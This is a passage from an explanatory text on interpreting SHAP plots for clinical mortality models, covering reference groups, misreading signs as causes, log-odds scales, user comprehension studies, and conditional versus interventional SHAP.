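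Dependence plots also show interactions, because patients with the same measured value can have different SHAP values. In the NHANES I model, colouring the dots by age shows the interaction between age and blood pressure. High readings add more risk in younger people. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that this is because high blood pressure is less surprising in older people and may take time to cause fatal complications. The software can choose the colouring feature automatically, but it picks only one, so an interaction with another feature may remain hidden.

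Vertical spread in a summary plot shows how many patients have similar SHAP values, but in a dependence plot, SHAP's documentation attributes it to interactions between features. That interpretation is safe when SHAP values are calculated exactly, as in Tree SHAP. When they are estimated by sampling, some of the spread is noise.

Some interactions are easy to miss even in an ordinary dependence plot. In the NHANES I example, being a man always raises the predicted risk, but the gap between men and women varies with age and is largest at about 60. Plotting the interaction values for age and sex on their own makes this visible. Developers can provide these charts without waiting for clinicians to ask. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, which covers a children's sepsis model, presents a bar chart, a summary plot and dependence plots together.

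### One patient's reasons

A summary plot doesn't link a patient's dots across the rows. A reader can see that someone has a lactate contribution of +1.00, but not whether the same person is old or young. A patient-level plot shows all the contributions for one patient. In a waterfall plot for patient B, the prediction starts at the baseline of −2.0. Age lowers it to −2.4, potassium lowers it further to −2.6, and lactate raises it to −1.6, which is a risk of 17%. A force plot shows the same contributions as red and blue segments pushing in opposite directions along a line.

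The numbers on these plots are easy to mislabel. *Using machine learning for predicting cancer-specific mortality in bladder cancer patients* reports "SHAP values" of −0.821 and 1.027 for two patients, with predicted mortality of 0.31 and 0.74. Converting the reported values from log-odds gives exactly those probabilities, so they are the model's total outputs, including the baseline, not the contribution of any feature. A clinician who mistook −0.821 for a contribution might think something had strongly protected the first patient.

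Patient-level plots are more useful for following up an unusual dot on the summary plot than for finding patterns. They can't replace the summary plot because nobody can look through thousands of them for a pattern.

### Subgroups, gaps and missing rows

A summary plot also combines all patients, so if a feature raises the predictions for one group and lowers them for another, its row may show no clear pattern. *Explainable SHAP-XGBoost models for in-hospital mortality after myocardial infarction* describes a model of 457,096 hospital admissions for heart attack, followed by separate models for eight subgroups defined by sex, type of heart attack, or both. Training separate models can show which features best predict death in each group. A hospital that uses one model for everyone needs only a separate plot of that model's SHAP values for each group.

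A feature's importance can vary a lot between groups. *A Multicohort Machine Learning Framework to Predict Mortality in Elderly Patients* reports an average SHAP value for age of about 0.10 in European and American surveys of people with heart disease, but 0.056 in a Chinese one. The developers trained the model on the European data, so the lower value probably reflects a different spread of ages or a different reference group rather than a change in how the model uses age.

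Missing values are visible only if the developers left them blank. shapiq, a package that adapts SHAP's plotting code, draws them as grey dots. A grey cluster on the right would mean that a missing result raises the prediction. But shapiq draws the grey dots at half the usual opacity and then draws the coloured dots over them, so they can be hidden in a crowded row. In a dependence plot, SHAP marks missing values with grey ticks along the vertical axis. If the developers replaced missing values with averages before training, both charts show those averages as if they were measurements.

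A SHAP summary plot shows at most ten features by default, which leaves out at least 69 of the 79 in the NHANES I model. Features that carry similar information can rank lower because SHAP splits the credit among them. In the five-year model of Qiu and colleagues, arm circumference ranked fourth and body mass index only 56th, although both belong to a group of weight-related features that carry much the same information about death. A reviewer who saw only the top ten wouldn't know that the model included body mass index. Developers should supply the full list of features with the plot, and a second version of the plot sorted by each feature's largest SHAP value.

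### How the reference patients change the picture

A summary plot depends on both the patients shown as dots and the reference patients who set the baseline. In the five-patient example, these were the same people. Suppose instead that the reference group has the same ages as before, but half of its members have high lactate. The average lactate term rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The lactate values for the four patients with normal lactate move from −0.25 to −0.625, and patient B's moves from +1.00 to +0.625. The average size for lactate is now 0.625, so lactate replaces age in the top row, even though the model, the five patients and their predicted risks haven't changed.

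Liu, Ning and colleagues, in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested this on a real mortality model. They trained a neural network (AUC 0.827) on 21 features from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, where 8.8% of patients died. They calculated SHAP values with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, using one reference group with 8.8% deaths and another with 50%.

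With the first group, the researchers marked 14 dots that didn't fit the trend in their rows, including one in the age row. With the second group, all but three of those dots fit the trend. The rows for heart rate, lactate and systolic blood pressure also moved up, and those for creatinine, temperature and chloride moved down, but the features at the very top and bottom stayed much the same.

Liu and colleagues then balanced the patients on the plot as well, keeping everyone who died and a similar number of survivors. Two more of the odd dots disappeared. The only one left belonged to a patient with one of the highest chloride levels. When the researchers replaced that level with the most similar patient's, the SHAP value became negative, like those of other patients with high chloride. They concluded that this patient was a genuine outlier and that the other dots had been noise.

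That conclusion is only partly convincing. In a model that adds up its terms, changing the reference group shifts every dot in a row by the same amount, as it did with lactate. A dot can move relative to its neighbours only because of interactions in the network or errors in the approximation. The researchers marked only five odd dots when they used another approximation, Gradient SHAP, so the choice of method probably explains part of the effect. If the other dots came from interactions, they might have been what a reviewer should see.

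Liu and colleagues also checked the rankings by training new networks on only the highest-ranked features. The AUC with the top three features was 0.733 using the original ranking and 0.747 using the balanced one. With the top 12, the difference almost disappeared. This is modest evidence that the balanced ranking is better for picking a short list of useful predictors, but it doesn't establish that the balanced ranking describes the original network more accurately.

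The choice of reference group also changes what the plot explains. With 8.8% deaths in the reference group, the plot shows why a patient's predicted risk differs from that of a typical intensive-care patient. A group with 50% deaths may help to separate the patients who died from those who survived, but clinicians will never see a ward with that mix of patients. The 8.8% group is therefore the more natural default for a clinical review. Developers can add the plot based on the 50% group as a check and state the make-up of both groups in the captions. Reviewers can start with the records of patients whose dots look odd in both plots.

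## What a positive or negative contribution does not mean

Readers easily mistake a SHAP value for a claim about the patient's body or treatment. Most of the examples below use the invented model from the five-patient plot. Its log-odds start at −5.05 and increase by 0.04 per year of age, 1.25 for high lactate and 0.5 for abnormal potassium.

### Negative values and "protection"

In this model, lactate can raise the log-odds but never lower them. Patient A's normal lactate still got a SHAP value of −0.25, because one of the five patients in the reference group had high lactate, which raised the group's average log-odds. The negative value means that patient A lacked a danger sign that someone else in the group had, not that normal lactate was protective.

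Researchers often describe negative contributions as protective. *Systemic immune dysregulation and local barrier failure as predictors of septic shock*, a study of people with appendicitis, reports that higher PNI, a score of immune and nutritional status, "exhibited a substantial protective effect". The summary plot shows only that higher PNI lowered the model's prediction of septic shock. Doctors calculate PNI from blood albumin and the lymphocyte count, which both tend to fall in severe infections, so a high score may just identify patients who were less ill when the blood was taken. A doctor who took "protective" literally might try to prevent septic shock by improving patients' nutrition, but the plot is not evidence that this would work.

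A dangerous condition can get negative SHAP values if staff treated patients with that condition more intensively. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* uses the safer wording that the sign is the direction in which a feature shifts a prediction relative to the baseline and has no causal meaning.

### What would happen if the feature changed

Patient C's potassium of 6.1 contributes +0.30, but bringing it back to normal would lower the predicted log-odds by 0.50, not 0.30, because the model's potassium term would fall from 0.50 to zero. The SHAP value is smaller because it is measured relative to the group's average potassium term, 0.20, rather than to the term at normal potassium.

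Interactions can make the gap much larger. In the earlier example, Model A outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both, fever contributes +30, but the output falls by 80 if the fever goes away.

A SHAP value generally doesn't show how far the prediction would fall if you removed one feature. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compares SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that does measure this by setting one feature to a healthy value and recording the drop in the prediction. One of the paper's invented patients is a 65-year-old woman with a predicted 31.9% risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. The prediction falls by 30.8 percentage points without her difficulty swallowing, by 28.7 if her age is 40, and by 22.1 without her indigestion. These drops total 81.6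 points, far more than her entire risk. SHAP divides the features' joint effects among them, which is why its values add up correctly but generally differ from these drops.

A SHAP contribution describes only the model's output. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* makes the general point that these methods explain the model rather than the world. Suppose patient C's blood cells burst in the sample tube, releasing potassium and giving a falsely high result. A repeat test would lower the predicted risk, but the patient would be as ill as before.

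Doctors can see the danger of acting on a model's explanation when the change involves a familiar treatment. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German heart-care professionals about a model that predicts sudden worsening of heart failure. One explanation listed changes in blood results that would lower the prediction, including higher haemoglobin. A cardiologist warned that this might lead someone to give a transfusion wrongly. Another participant said that doctors can't directly influence NT-proBNP, the blood marker with the most weight in the model.

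*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* gives an example in which reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce "predicted risk". In the version for clinicians, the same reduction would "decrease risk by 15%". Omitting "predicted" turns a description of the software into medical advice, and at least one clinician took it that way: "I can tell the patient what to change". These statements were separate from the SHAP plots, but a reader can easily make the same mistake with a SHAP value.

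Warnings in the text may not be enough to prevent readers from treating SHAP contributions as causes. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* observes that authors sometimes describe important features as causes of disease without noticing. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, warns that a feature's high SHAP importance is no evidence that changing it would change the outcome. But it also recommends using the explanations to counsel patients, who will probably take them as reasons for the outcome.

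*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025) argues that readers find it hard to avoid a causal interpretation. As a result, doctors may wrongly trust a model because the explanation confirms what they already believe, or dismiss a good one because a contribution conflicts with what they know. The paper proposes basing trust on rigorous validation and studies of the model's effects instead. But validation alone can miss faults like the one in the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk.

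### The same patient with the opposite sign

Suppose a 70-year-old has high lactate and normal potassium. The model's log-odds are −5.05 + 2.80 + 1.25 + 0 = −1.00, a predicted risk of 27%. Developers could explain this prediction with either of two reference groups:

- **All adult admissions:** the average age is 55, 4% have high lactate and 20% have abnormal potassium.
- **A ward for older patients:** the average age is 80, 20% have high lactate and 40% have abnormal potassium.

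| Reference group | Baseline | Age | Lactate | Potassium | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adult admissions | −2.70 | +0.60 | +1.20 | −0.10 | −1.00 |
| Ward for older patients | −1.40 | −0.40 | +1.00 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

Compared with a typical adult in the hospital, the patient's age contributes 0.04 × (70 − 55) = +0.60. Compared with a typical patient on the ward, it contributes 0.04 × (70 − 80) = −0.40. Both values are correct. The patient, the model and the predicted risk are the same in both cases, and only the comparison group differs.

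The ward's plot shows being 70 as an advantage only in comparison with being 80, which a doctor who saw only that plot might not realize. Each extra year still adds 0.04, whichever reference group the developers choose.

Rago and colleagues used a single healthy person as the baseline instead of a group average. This person was the same sex as the patient, 40 years old and free of symptoms, with a body mass index (BMI) of 25. Against such a baseline, most of a sick patient's contributions will be positive. For the 65-year-old woman, five of the six features on the chart raised the prediction, and the sixth, her BMI of 30.6, lowered it slightly. This model gives a slightly lower risk for a BMI of 30.6 than for one of 25, but that doesn't mean that obesity protects against cancer.

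### Log-odds are not percentage points

The 70-year-old's contributions of +1.20 for lactate and −0.40 for age are in log-odds, not percentage points. The +1.20 obviously can't mean 120 percentage points, but a reader could easily take the −0.40 to mean a drop of 40. Without the +1.20 for lactate, the patient's risk would be 10% instead of 27%, so lactate's contribution amounts to 17 percentage points here.

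Some developers report contributions on the scale of the risk itself, and others report them in log-odds. *Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* describes an intensive-care patient with a predicted mortality of 0.84 and attributes 0.31 of that, or 31 percentage points, to the ratio of two blood proteins, CRP and albumin. *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, which describes software that classifies doctors' notes, reports contributions in log-odds. On that scale, +0.31 multiplies the odds by about 1.36, which would raise a probability of 10% to only 13%. If a chart's axis says only "SHAP value", the reader can't tell which scale it uses.

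### Small contributions from important features

Patient C, aged 65, has a SHAP value of 0.00 for age, even though age adds 2.6 to this patient's log-odds, more than high lactate and abnormal potassium combined could add. The SHAP value is zero only because 65 is the average age in the group, so age doesn't set this patient apart from the average.

A whole row can also be zero, even for a feature the model relies on heavily. If every patient in the reference group and on the plot is on a ventilator, ventilation contributes zero for all of them. Rare but dangerous conditions can also rank low on the plot, as explained in the section on summary plots.

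A feature may also have small SHAP values because other features provide the same information. A model that includes lactate and urine output may make little use of blood pressure, since all three can show that the circulation is failing. Staff still have to measure blood pressure to choose and adjust treatment, so a narrow range of SHAP values on the plot is not a reason to stop ordering a test.

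### Comparing two models

Suppose one hospital's model adds 1.25 to the log-odds if lactate on arrival is 4 or higher. A second model adds 0.625 if lactate on arrival is 4 or higher, and another 0.625 if the highest lactate of the first day is. If the two measurements always fall on the same side of 4, both models give each patient the same prediction. In a group where 20% of patients have high lactate, a patient with high lactate has a SHAP value of +1.00 for lactate on arrival in the first model, but +0.50 for each of the two measurements in the second.

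A reader comparing the rows for lactate on arrival would think that lactate matters half as much in the second model. Adding up the contributions of closely related features before comparing the models fixes this, but it won't fix a difference in scale or reference group.

When two models' SHAP values are on different scales, the feature with the larger value can have the smaller effect on predicted risk. In the sepsis mortality model, the ratio of CRP to albumin has an average contribution of 0.32, apparently on the probability scale, which would be 32 percentage points. Age in the five-patient example has an average contribution of 0.48 in log-odds, and a contribution of that size can change a predicted risk by at most 12 percentage points. If reviewers want to compare two models, the developers should calculate both sets of SHAP values for the same patients, with the same reference group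 and on the same scale.

### How well people read SHAP plots

Even data scientists make mistakes with SHAP. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. Each participant worked with either SHAP or an additive model whose curves can be read directly. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise for the first 11 people. One was a pair of columns that both recorded education and so split the credit, like the two lactate measurements, and only three people noticed it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values, but assumed that such a popular tool must show them for a good reason.

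Part of the difficulty comes from SHAP itself. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there is no standard procedure for turning the values into a statement about how a model behaves. Users have to interpret the numbers themselves, and they may use them to justify a judgement even if their interpretation is wrong. Experience may help. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues studied 23 data scientists and found that novices explored such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency.

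Rago and colleagues tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, most of whom had never used a medical AI tool. Participants saw bar charts, each for one invented patient and with a written explanation of how to read it. They had to name the most important feature in each of four charts, and 86% of the students got at least three right. But when participants had to choose the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options, their results for SHAP were close to guessing. The estimated chance of a correct answer was about 32% for the public and 24% for the students, with wide margins of error, compared with 25% for a random choice. One of the wrong options was a natural misreading, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature".

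Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too hard. The correct option for SHAP described "a representative importance" based on "different configurations" of other features, and someone could use a chart sensibly without recognising that wording. But the students had read an explanation of the percentages on the previous page, so it seems that people can learn to identify the longest bar without understanding what its length means.

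Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results, in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*. They showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, the sepsis tool's screen with and without SHAP values, using real, de-identified cases. Each clinician completed eight assessments, and together they interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240, an error rate of about 2%. There were only five errors, so at least 25 of the 30 clinicians made none.

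These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Rago and colleagues. Watson and colleagues tested whether clinicians could use one screen, and recognising which results raised or lowered a score is much easier than defining a SHAP value. A clinician could score perfectly on the easier task and still believe that a negative value means protection. Patient-level values on a finished product are also easier to read than thousands of dots on a summary plot. Watson's team had a stake in the result, since at least four of its members had worked on the paper that introduced the tool.

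### Liking a plot

Watson and colleagues also asked clinicians whether the SHAP values had improved their understanding of how the tool reached its result. The clinicians said yes in all 240 assessments, including the five in which they had misread the values.

Haas and colleagues similarly found that 12 of their 15 participants ranked SHAP first among three kinds of explanation and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction. But seven were unsure or mistaken about something in the chart, such as what a SHAP value is. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." At least four participants must have both ranked SHAP first and been unsure or mistaken about the chart, because 12 and 7 add up to four more than 15.

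Nine participants praised the chart as a source of information about the prediction's accuracy, which SHAP can't provide. SHAP values add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), the SHAP explanations matched a COVID-19 model's output in all 50 cases that clinicians saw, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong.

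The ten clinicians in that study also preferred SHAP to two other methods, mainly because it was simple. They rated how understandable each explanation was but didn't have to show that they had understood it. Two clinicians rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or useful the explanations were. An average rating may therefore depend as much on which clinicians took part as on the plot.

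The rating of 4.5 out of 5 for SHAP's global plots in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* has the same weakness. The ten clinicians rated how useful they found the plots, which is good evidence that clinicians would be willing to look at them. The rating doesn't show whether they understood what a dot, a colour or the zero line meant, because a clinician could misread every row and still give the plots 5 out of 5.

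Clear explanations may even encourage some errors. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an online study in which 200 people used four kinds of explanation, one of them based on feature importance. An easily understood explanation could still lead people to draw conclusions about things it didn't cover, because they were less alert to its limits. A summary plot omits a lot, including whether any of its features cause death.

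### Labels and training

In the interviews by Haas and colleagues, a short introduction to each method didn't prevent confusion about axis labels and units, but a brief explanation cleared it up. Haas and colleagues recommend plain-language legends, reference ranges, short tutorials and a growing collection of example patients. They think extensive technical teaching could become a burden, and few participants asked for detail about what SHAP values are.

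The charts used by Rago and colleagues printed the patient's value in bold and the baseline value in grey beside each bar. This is a good defence against the sign-change problem because readers can see that the comparison is between 65 and 40. But people still didn't choose the correct definition clearly more often than they would have by guessing. Some readers prefer words to charts. Participants in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me" and asked for text or examples. In the study by Rago and colleagues, both the public and the students felt that they understood Occlusion-1 as text better than the SHAP charts, but they were no better at picking its definition.

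Colours also need a label. Red usually marks a high feature value in a summary plot, but a feature that raises the prediction in a force plot. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* covers the tool that Watson and colleagues studied. Its sample report prints results outside the normal range in red, with an arrow for high or low. A clinician who moves between these displays could easily misinterpret the red.

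Varied cases seem to make training more effective. In the user study *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people understood SHAP explanations less well when a case was close to the line between two predicted outcomes. The more varied the cases they studied, the better they could predict what the model would do. Seeing cases the model had got wrong also helped, most clearly with LIME, another explanation method. A training session for reviewers should therefore include borderline patients and some of the model's mistakes as well as textbook cases.

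None of these studies compared clinicians' error rates on a mortality model's summary plot with and without a particular label. Until someone does, developers will have to make a reasonable guess. A caption for the first reference group in the sign-change example might read:

SHAP values are in log-odds, and zero represents the model's average output for all adult admissions (average age 55). Dots to the left of zero mark feature values that lowered a patient's prediction relative to that average. They do not show that the feature protects patients or that changing it would help.

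Developers can check whether the caption works by asking each reviewer a few questions before the review starts. For example, they could show the 70-year-old's age contribution of −0.40 and ask whether the model would predict a higher or lower risk for the same patient at 71. The correct answer is higher, and a reviewer who says "lower" needs more help before judging any of the features.

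## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A reviewer who sees insurance status near the top of a summary plot will probably say that the model relies on it. This could mean three different things:

1. The model's output changes if someone alters the patient's insurance status and nothing else.
2. Insurance status carries information about which patients die.
3. The model would be less accurate without insurance status.

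Strictly speaking, only the first is reliance, because it concerns what the model does with its input. The second is a fact about patients, true whether or not anyone builds a model. The third depends on which other features could make up for the loss.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) formally defines the second and third. R(S) is the lowest average prediction error any model could achieve using only the features in S.

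- Information that feature j carries alone: R(no features) − R(j)
- Accuracy lost without feature j: R(all features except j) − R(all features)

If a hospital records weight in both kilograms and pounds, either column alone may carry a lot of information, but leaving one out loses none. The Shapley formula can also divide accuracy among features, and it would give each column half the credit for the information they share. *MinShap* (2026) warns against using such values to choose features, because a feature that adds nothing to the others can still get a positive score. These quantities all describe the best possible model, so a reviewer can't use them to determine whether the hospital's own model uses the kilograms, the pounds or both.

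A model can rely on a feature that makes it less accurate. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) trained a mortality model on American survey data from 1999 to 2008, then switched weight from kilograms to pounds in some of the later data. The SHAP values for weight kept the same general shape, so the unit change would have been hard to spot on an ordinary plot. They could see it when they used SHAP to explain the model's error instead of its output, but only among people who had died. The model predicted lower risk for heavier people, so for survivors the inflated weights only made correct predictions more confident.

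### Two tests that always agree

A summary plot explains the model's output, but whether it shows the model's reliance on a feature depends on how the software simulates that feature when it is hidden.

Suppose a hospital runs two yes/no blood tests on every patient. The tests always agree, and half of the patients are positive on both. The mortality model uses only the first test, and outputs 0.5 if that test is positive and 0.1 if it is negative. The baseline is 0.3, so the output for a positive patient is 0.2 above the baseline, and SHAP divides this 0.2 between the two tests.

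Conditional SHAP fills in the hidden features using patients who match this one on the revealed features. Revealing the first test moves the expected output from 0.3 to 0.5, and the second test then adds nothing. But revealing the second test first also moves the expected output to 0.5, because everyone who is positive on the second test is positive on the first. Averaging over the two orders gives each test a SHAP value of 0.1.

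Interventional SHAP fills in the hidden features from the whole reference group, regardless of the patient's other values. Revealing the second test now leaves the expected output at 0.3, because half of the first-test results in the group are positive. Only the first test changes the output, so it gets the whole 0.2.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Does altering it change the output? | Yes | No |
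| Does it carry information about death? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a new model be less accurate without it? | No | No |
| Conditional SHAP value | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Interventional SHAP value | +0.2 | 0 |

The Shapley formula is the same in both cases. Only v(S), the expected output when the features in S are known, is different:

- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

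In both lines, f is the model, x is the patient and X is a random member of the reference group. X_rest is that member's values for the features outside S. Some researchers call the conditional version "observational" and the interventional version "marginal".

The tests don't have to agree perfectly for this to happen. If they agree in 90% of patients, conditional SHAP gives the unused test 0.08 and the other 0.12. The unused test gets zero only if the two are unrelated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example of the same form to prove that a non-zero conditional SHAP value doesn't imply that the output depends on the feature. SHAP's missingness property still holds because it concerns the expected output v(S), which changes when the unused test is revealed.

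A reviewer often can't tell from the software's name which version a plot shows. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but Kernel SHAP fills in hidden features as if they were independent of the known ones, which makes it interventional. Researchers usually class the original Tree SHAP as conditional, but it would give the second test a value of zero because, as Kumar and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, trees contain no information about features they don't use. Recent Tree SHAP releases default to the interventional version, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Sarpong and Commey want every paper to name the version, and the caption of a summary plot should name it too.

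### A proxy for race or insurance

Suppose the model uses insurance status but not race, and the two are closely correlated among the hospital's patients. Insurance status is then a proxy, a feature that carries information about another feature, in this case race.

Interventional SHAP assigns race a value of zero, and a reviewer would be right to conclude that changing the race entry in a patient's record wouldn't change the prediction. But average predictions could still differ between racial groups almost as much as they do between types of insurance, so the reviewer could be wrong to conclude that the model treats the groups alike. American lenders produced a similar result through redlining, by refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods and so to most of the Black families living there.

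Conditional SHAP gives race a share of the credit, which would alert the reviewer. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect with a linear model of death within five years among 25,535 people in the NHANES surveys. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some, and the other features became relatively less important. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, though they note that checking correlations could also find a proxy.

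The conditional version can also raise false alarms. Medicare, an American public insurance programme, mainly covers people aged 65 and over. If a model used age and ignored insurance, conditional SHAP would still give Medicare patients a positive contribution for insurance. If a reviewer then asked the developers to remove insurance from the model, its predictions wouldn't change.

Conditional values also depend on which features the developers include in the explanation. If they add a third blood test that always agrees with the other two, each test's share drops from 0.1 to about 0.067. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could disagree for this reason. Adding duplicates of a sensitive feature reduces its share.

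Conditional SHAP is also hard to calculate. The software has to estimate how the hidden features vary for every possible set of known ones, and 20 features have more than a million sets. Errors in those estimates affect the plot, even if the developers know the model exactly.

The hospital can check whether predictions differ by race without SHAP values, by comparing predictions and death rates between racial groups. SHAP is more useful for finding which inputs produce any difference.

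### Patients who could not exist

Interventional SHAP has a different drawback. To calculate the second blood test's contribution, it combines a positive second test with a negative first test, although no patient has that combination. This caused no error in the example because the model does not use the second test.

Suppose instead that the model outputs 0.9 for that impossible combination and is otherwise unchanged. Every real patient gets the same prediction as before. But revealing the second test first now raises the expected output from 0.3 to 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. Revealing the first test then lowers it to 0.5. Averaged over both orders, the first test gets zero and the second gets the whole 0.2. Changing the output for a patient who can't exist has moved the credit from the first test to the second. Conditional SHAP still gives each test 0.1.

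With mortality models, the software can combine feature values from different patients in many ways that no real patient could have. Karim and colleagues' features included the lowest and highest values of vital signs over 24 hours. If the software takes the lowest heart rate from one patient and the highest from another, it can create a patient whose lowest heart rate is 110 and whose highest is 85. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's output largely depends on chance details of its training.

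Someone could also exploit the problem deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations make the model look fair.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that choosing reference patients of similar age and sex might reduce unrealistic combinations. This seems sensible, but it also changes whom each patient is compared with, and it wouldn't stop the software from combining one patient's lowest heart rate with another's highest. People may also prefer a variant that makes unrealistic combinations even more common. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to one that does so by drawing every hidden feature separately.

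### Which version should reviewers use?

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional SHAP. They treat the model as a system whose inputs cause its output, which is a separate matter from whether blood pressure causes death. Interventional SHAP is based on what the model would output if someone typed a different blood pressure into the software. On this view, conditional SHAP confuses the effect of an input with the effects of other inputs correlated with it.

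Other researchers think the impossible patients are the bigger problem. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional version can produce implausibly large values for highly correlated features.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They call interventional SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and they tested each in a setting they expected to suit it.

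The first was a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster. But in a logistic regression, the interventional SHAP value is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting a feature to its average. That ranking was therefore almost certain to do better, so the experiment illustrates the difference between the versions more than it tests them.

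The second used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. They then trained a type of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. But interventional SHAP worked about as well with a regression that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

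Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to Chen and colleagues' view that being true to the model is best for most purposes, arguing that this takes the model out of the context in which people use it and so doesn't help anyone assess its effects on real populations.

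I expect the interventional version of SHAP to be the better default for clinical review when reviewers want to know whether the software uses a feature.

 For the separate question of whether predictions differ between groups of patients, a direct comparison of the groups is more reliable than either version.

### A zero for a feature that matters

Some objections apply even when the features are independent and the two versions agree. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) starts from a logical definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a patient's prediction if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features that guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

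SHAP can provably give an irrelevant feature a non-zero value, give a relevant feature a value of zero, do both for the same prediction, or rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The original proofs assume that all features are yes/no and that every combination of them is equally common. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the argument to models with continuous inputs and smooth outputs.

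One of their examples has only two features. With its outputs rescaled to percentages, it works like this:

| First test | Second test | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40% |
| Positive | Negative | 40% |
| Negative | Positive | 50% |
| Negative | Negative | 10% |

All four combinations are equally common, so the baseline is 35%. For a patient who is positive on both tests, the first result alone guarantees the prediction of 40%, so changing the second makes no difference. But revealing the first result raises the expected output by 5 points if it is revealed before the second, and lowers it by 5 if it is revealed after. SHAP averages these changes, so the first test gets zero and the second gets all 5 points above the baseline.

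One reply is that SHAP is meant to divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, not to identify which features guarantee the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva respond in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that the problem doesn't depend on their logical definition, because SHAP values also disagree with adversarial examples, which are small changes to the input that change the output. In the two-test example, only a change to the first test can alter this patient's prediction.

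A SHAP value of zero for one patient doesn't rule out that the model relies on the feature, as with the 65-year-old's zero for age in the five-patient example. But a summary plot shows more than one patient. In the two-test example, the first test gets +10 points for patients who are positive only on that test and −10 for those who are negative on both. A reviewer who looked at the first test's whole row would see that the model uses the test.

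The proofs show that misleading models exist, but not how often hospitals will build one. Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP's rankings with those from a corrected score based on logical relevance. On three datasets modelled with boosted trees, the average similarity between the two methods' top five features ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the models predicted mortality, and a low score shows only that the two methods disagree. Still, Létoffé and colleagues consider it error-prone to have domain experts check SHAP's results for complex models, which bears directly on clinical review.

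### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, you can't infer from a feature's SHAP value alone how a model's prediction would change if the feature changed. Suppose lactate is a model's only feature. A patient with a lactate of 4 has a predicted risk of 30%, and the average prediction is 10%, so the SHAP value is +20 percentage points. It would be the same whether the model predicted 50% or 20% at a lactate of 5, as long as predictions for other patients kept the average at 10%. You therefore can't tell from the SHAP value whether the predicted risk rises or falls from 4 to 5.

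The theorem covers any method that has local accuracy and that, when the model is a sum of separate curves, gives each feature the same contribution it would get from its own curve alone. SHAP has both properties.

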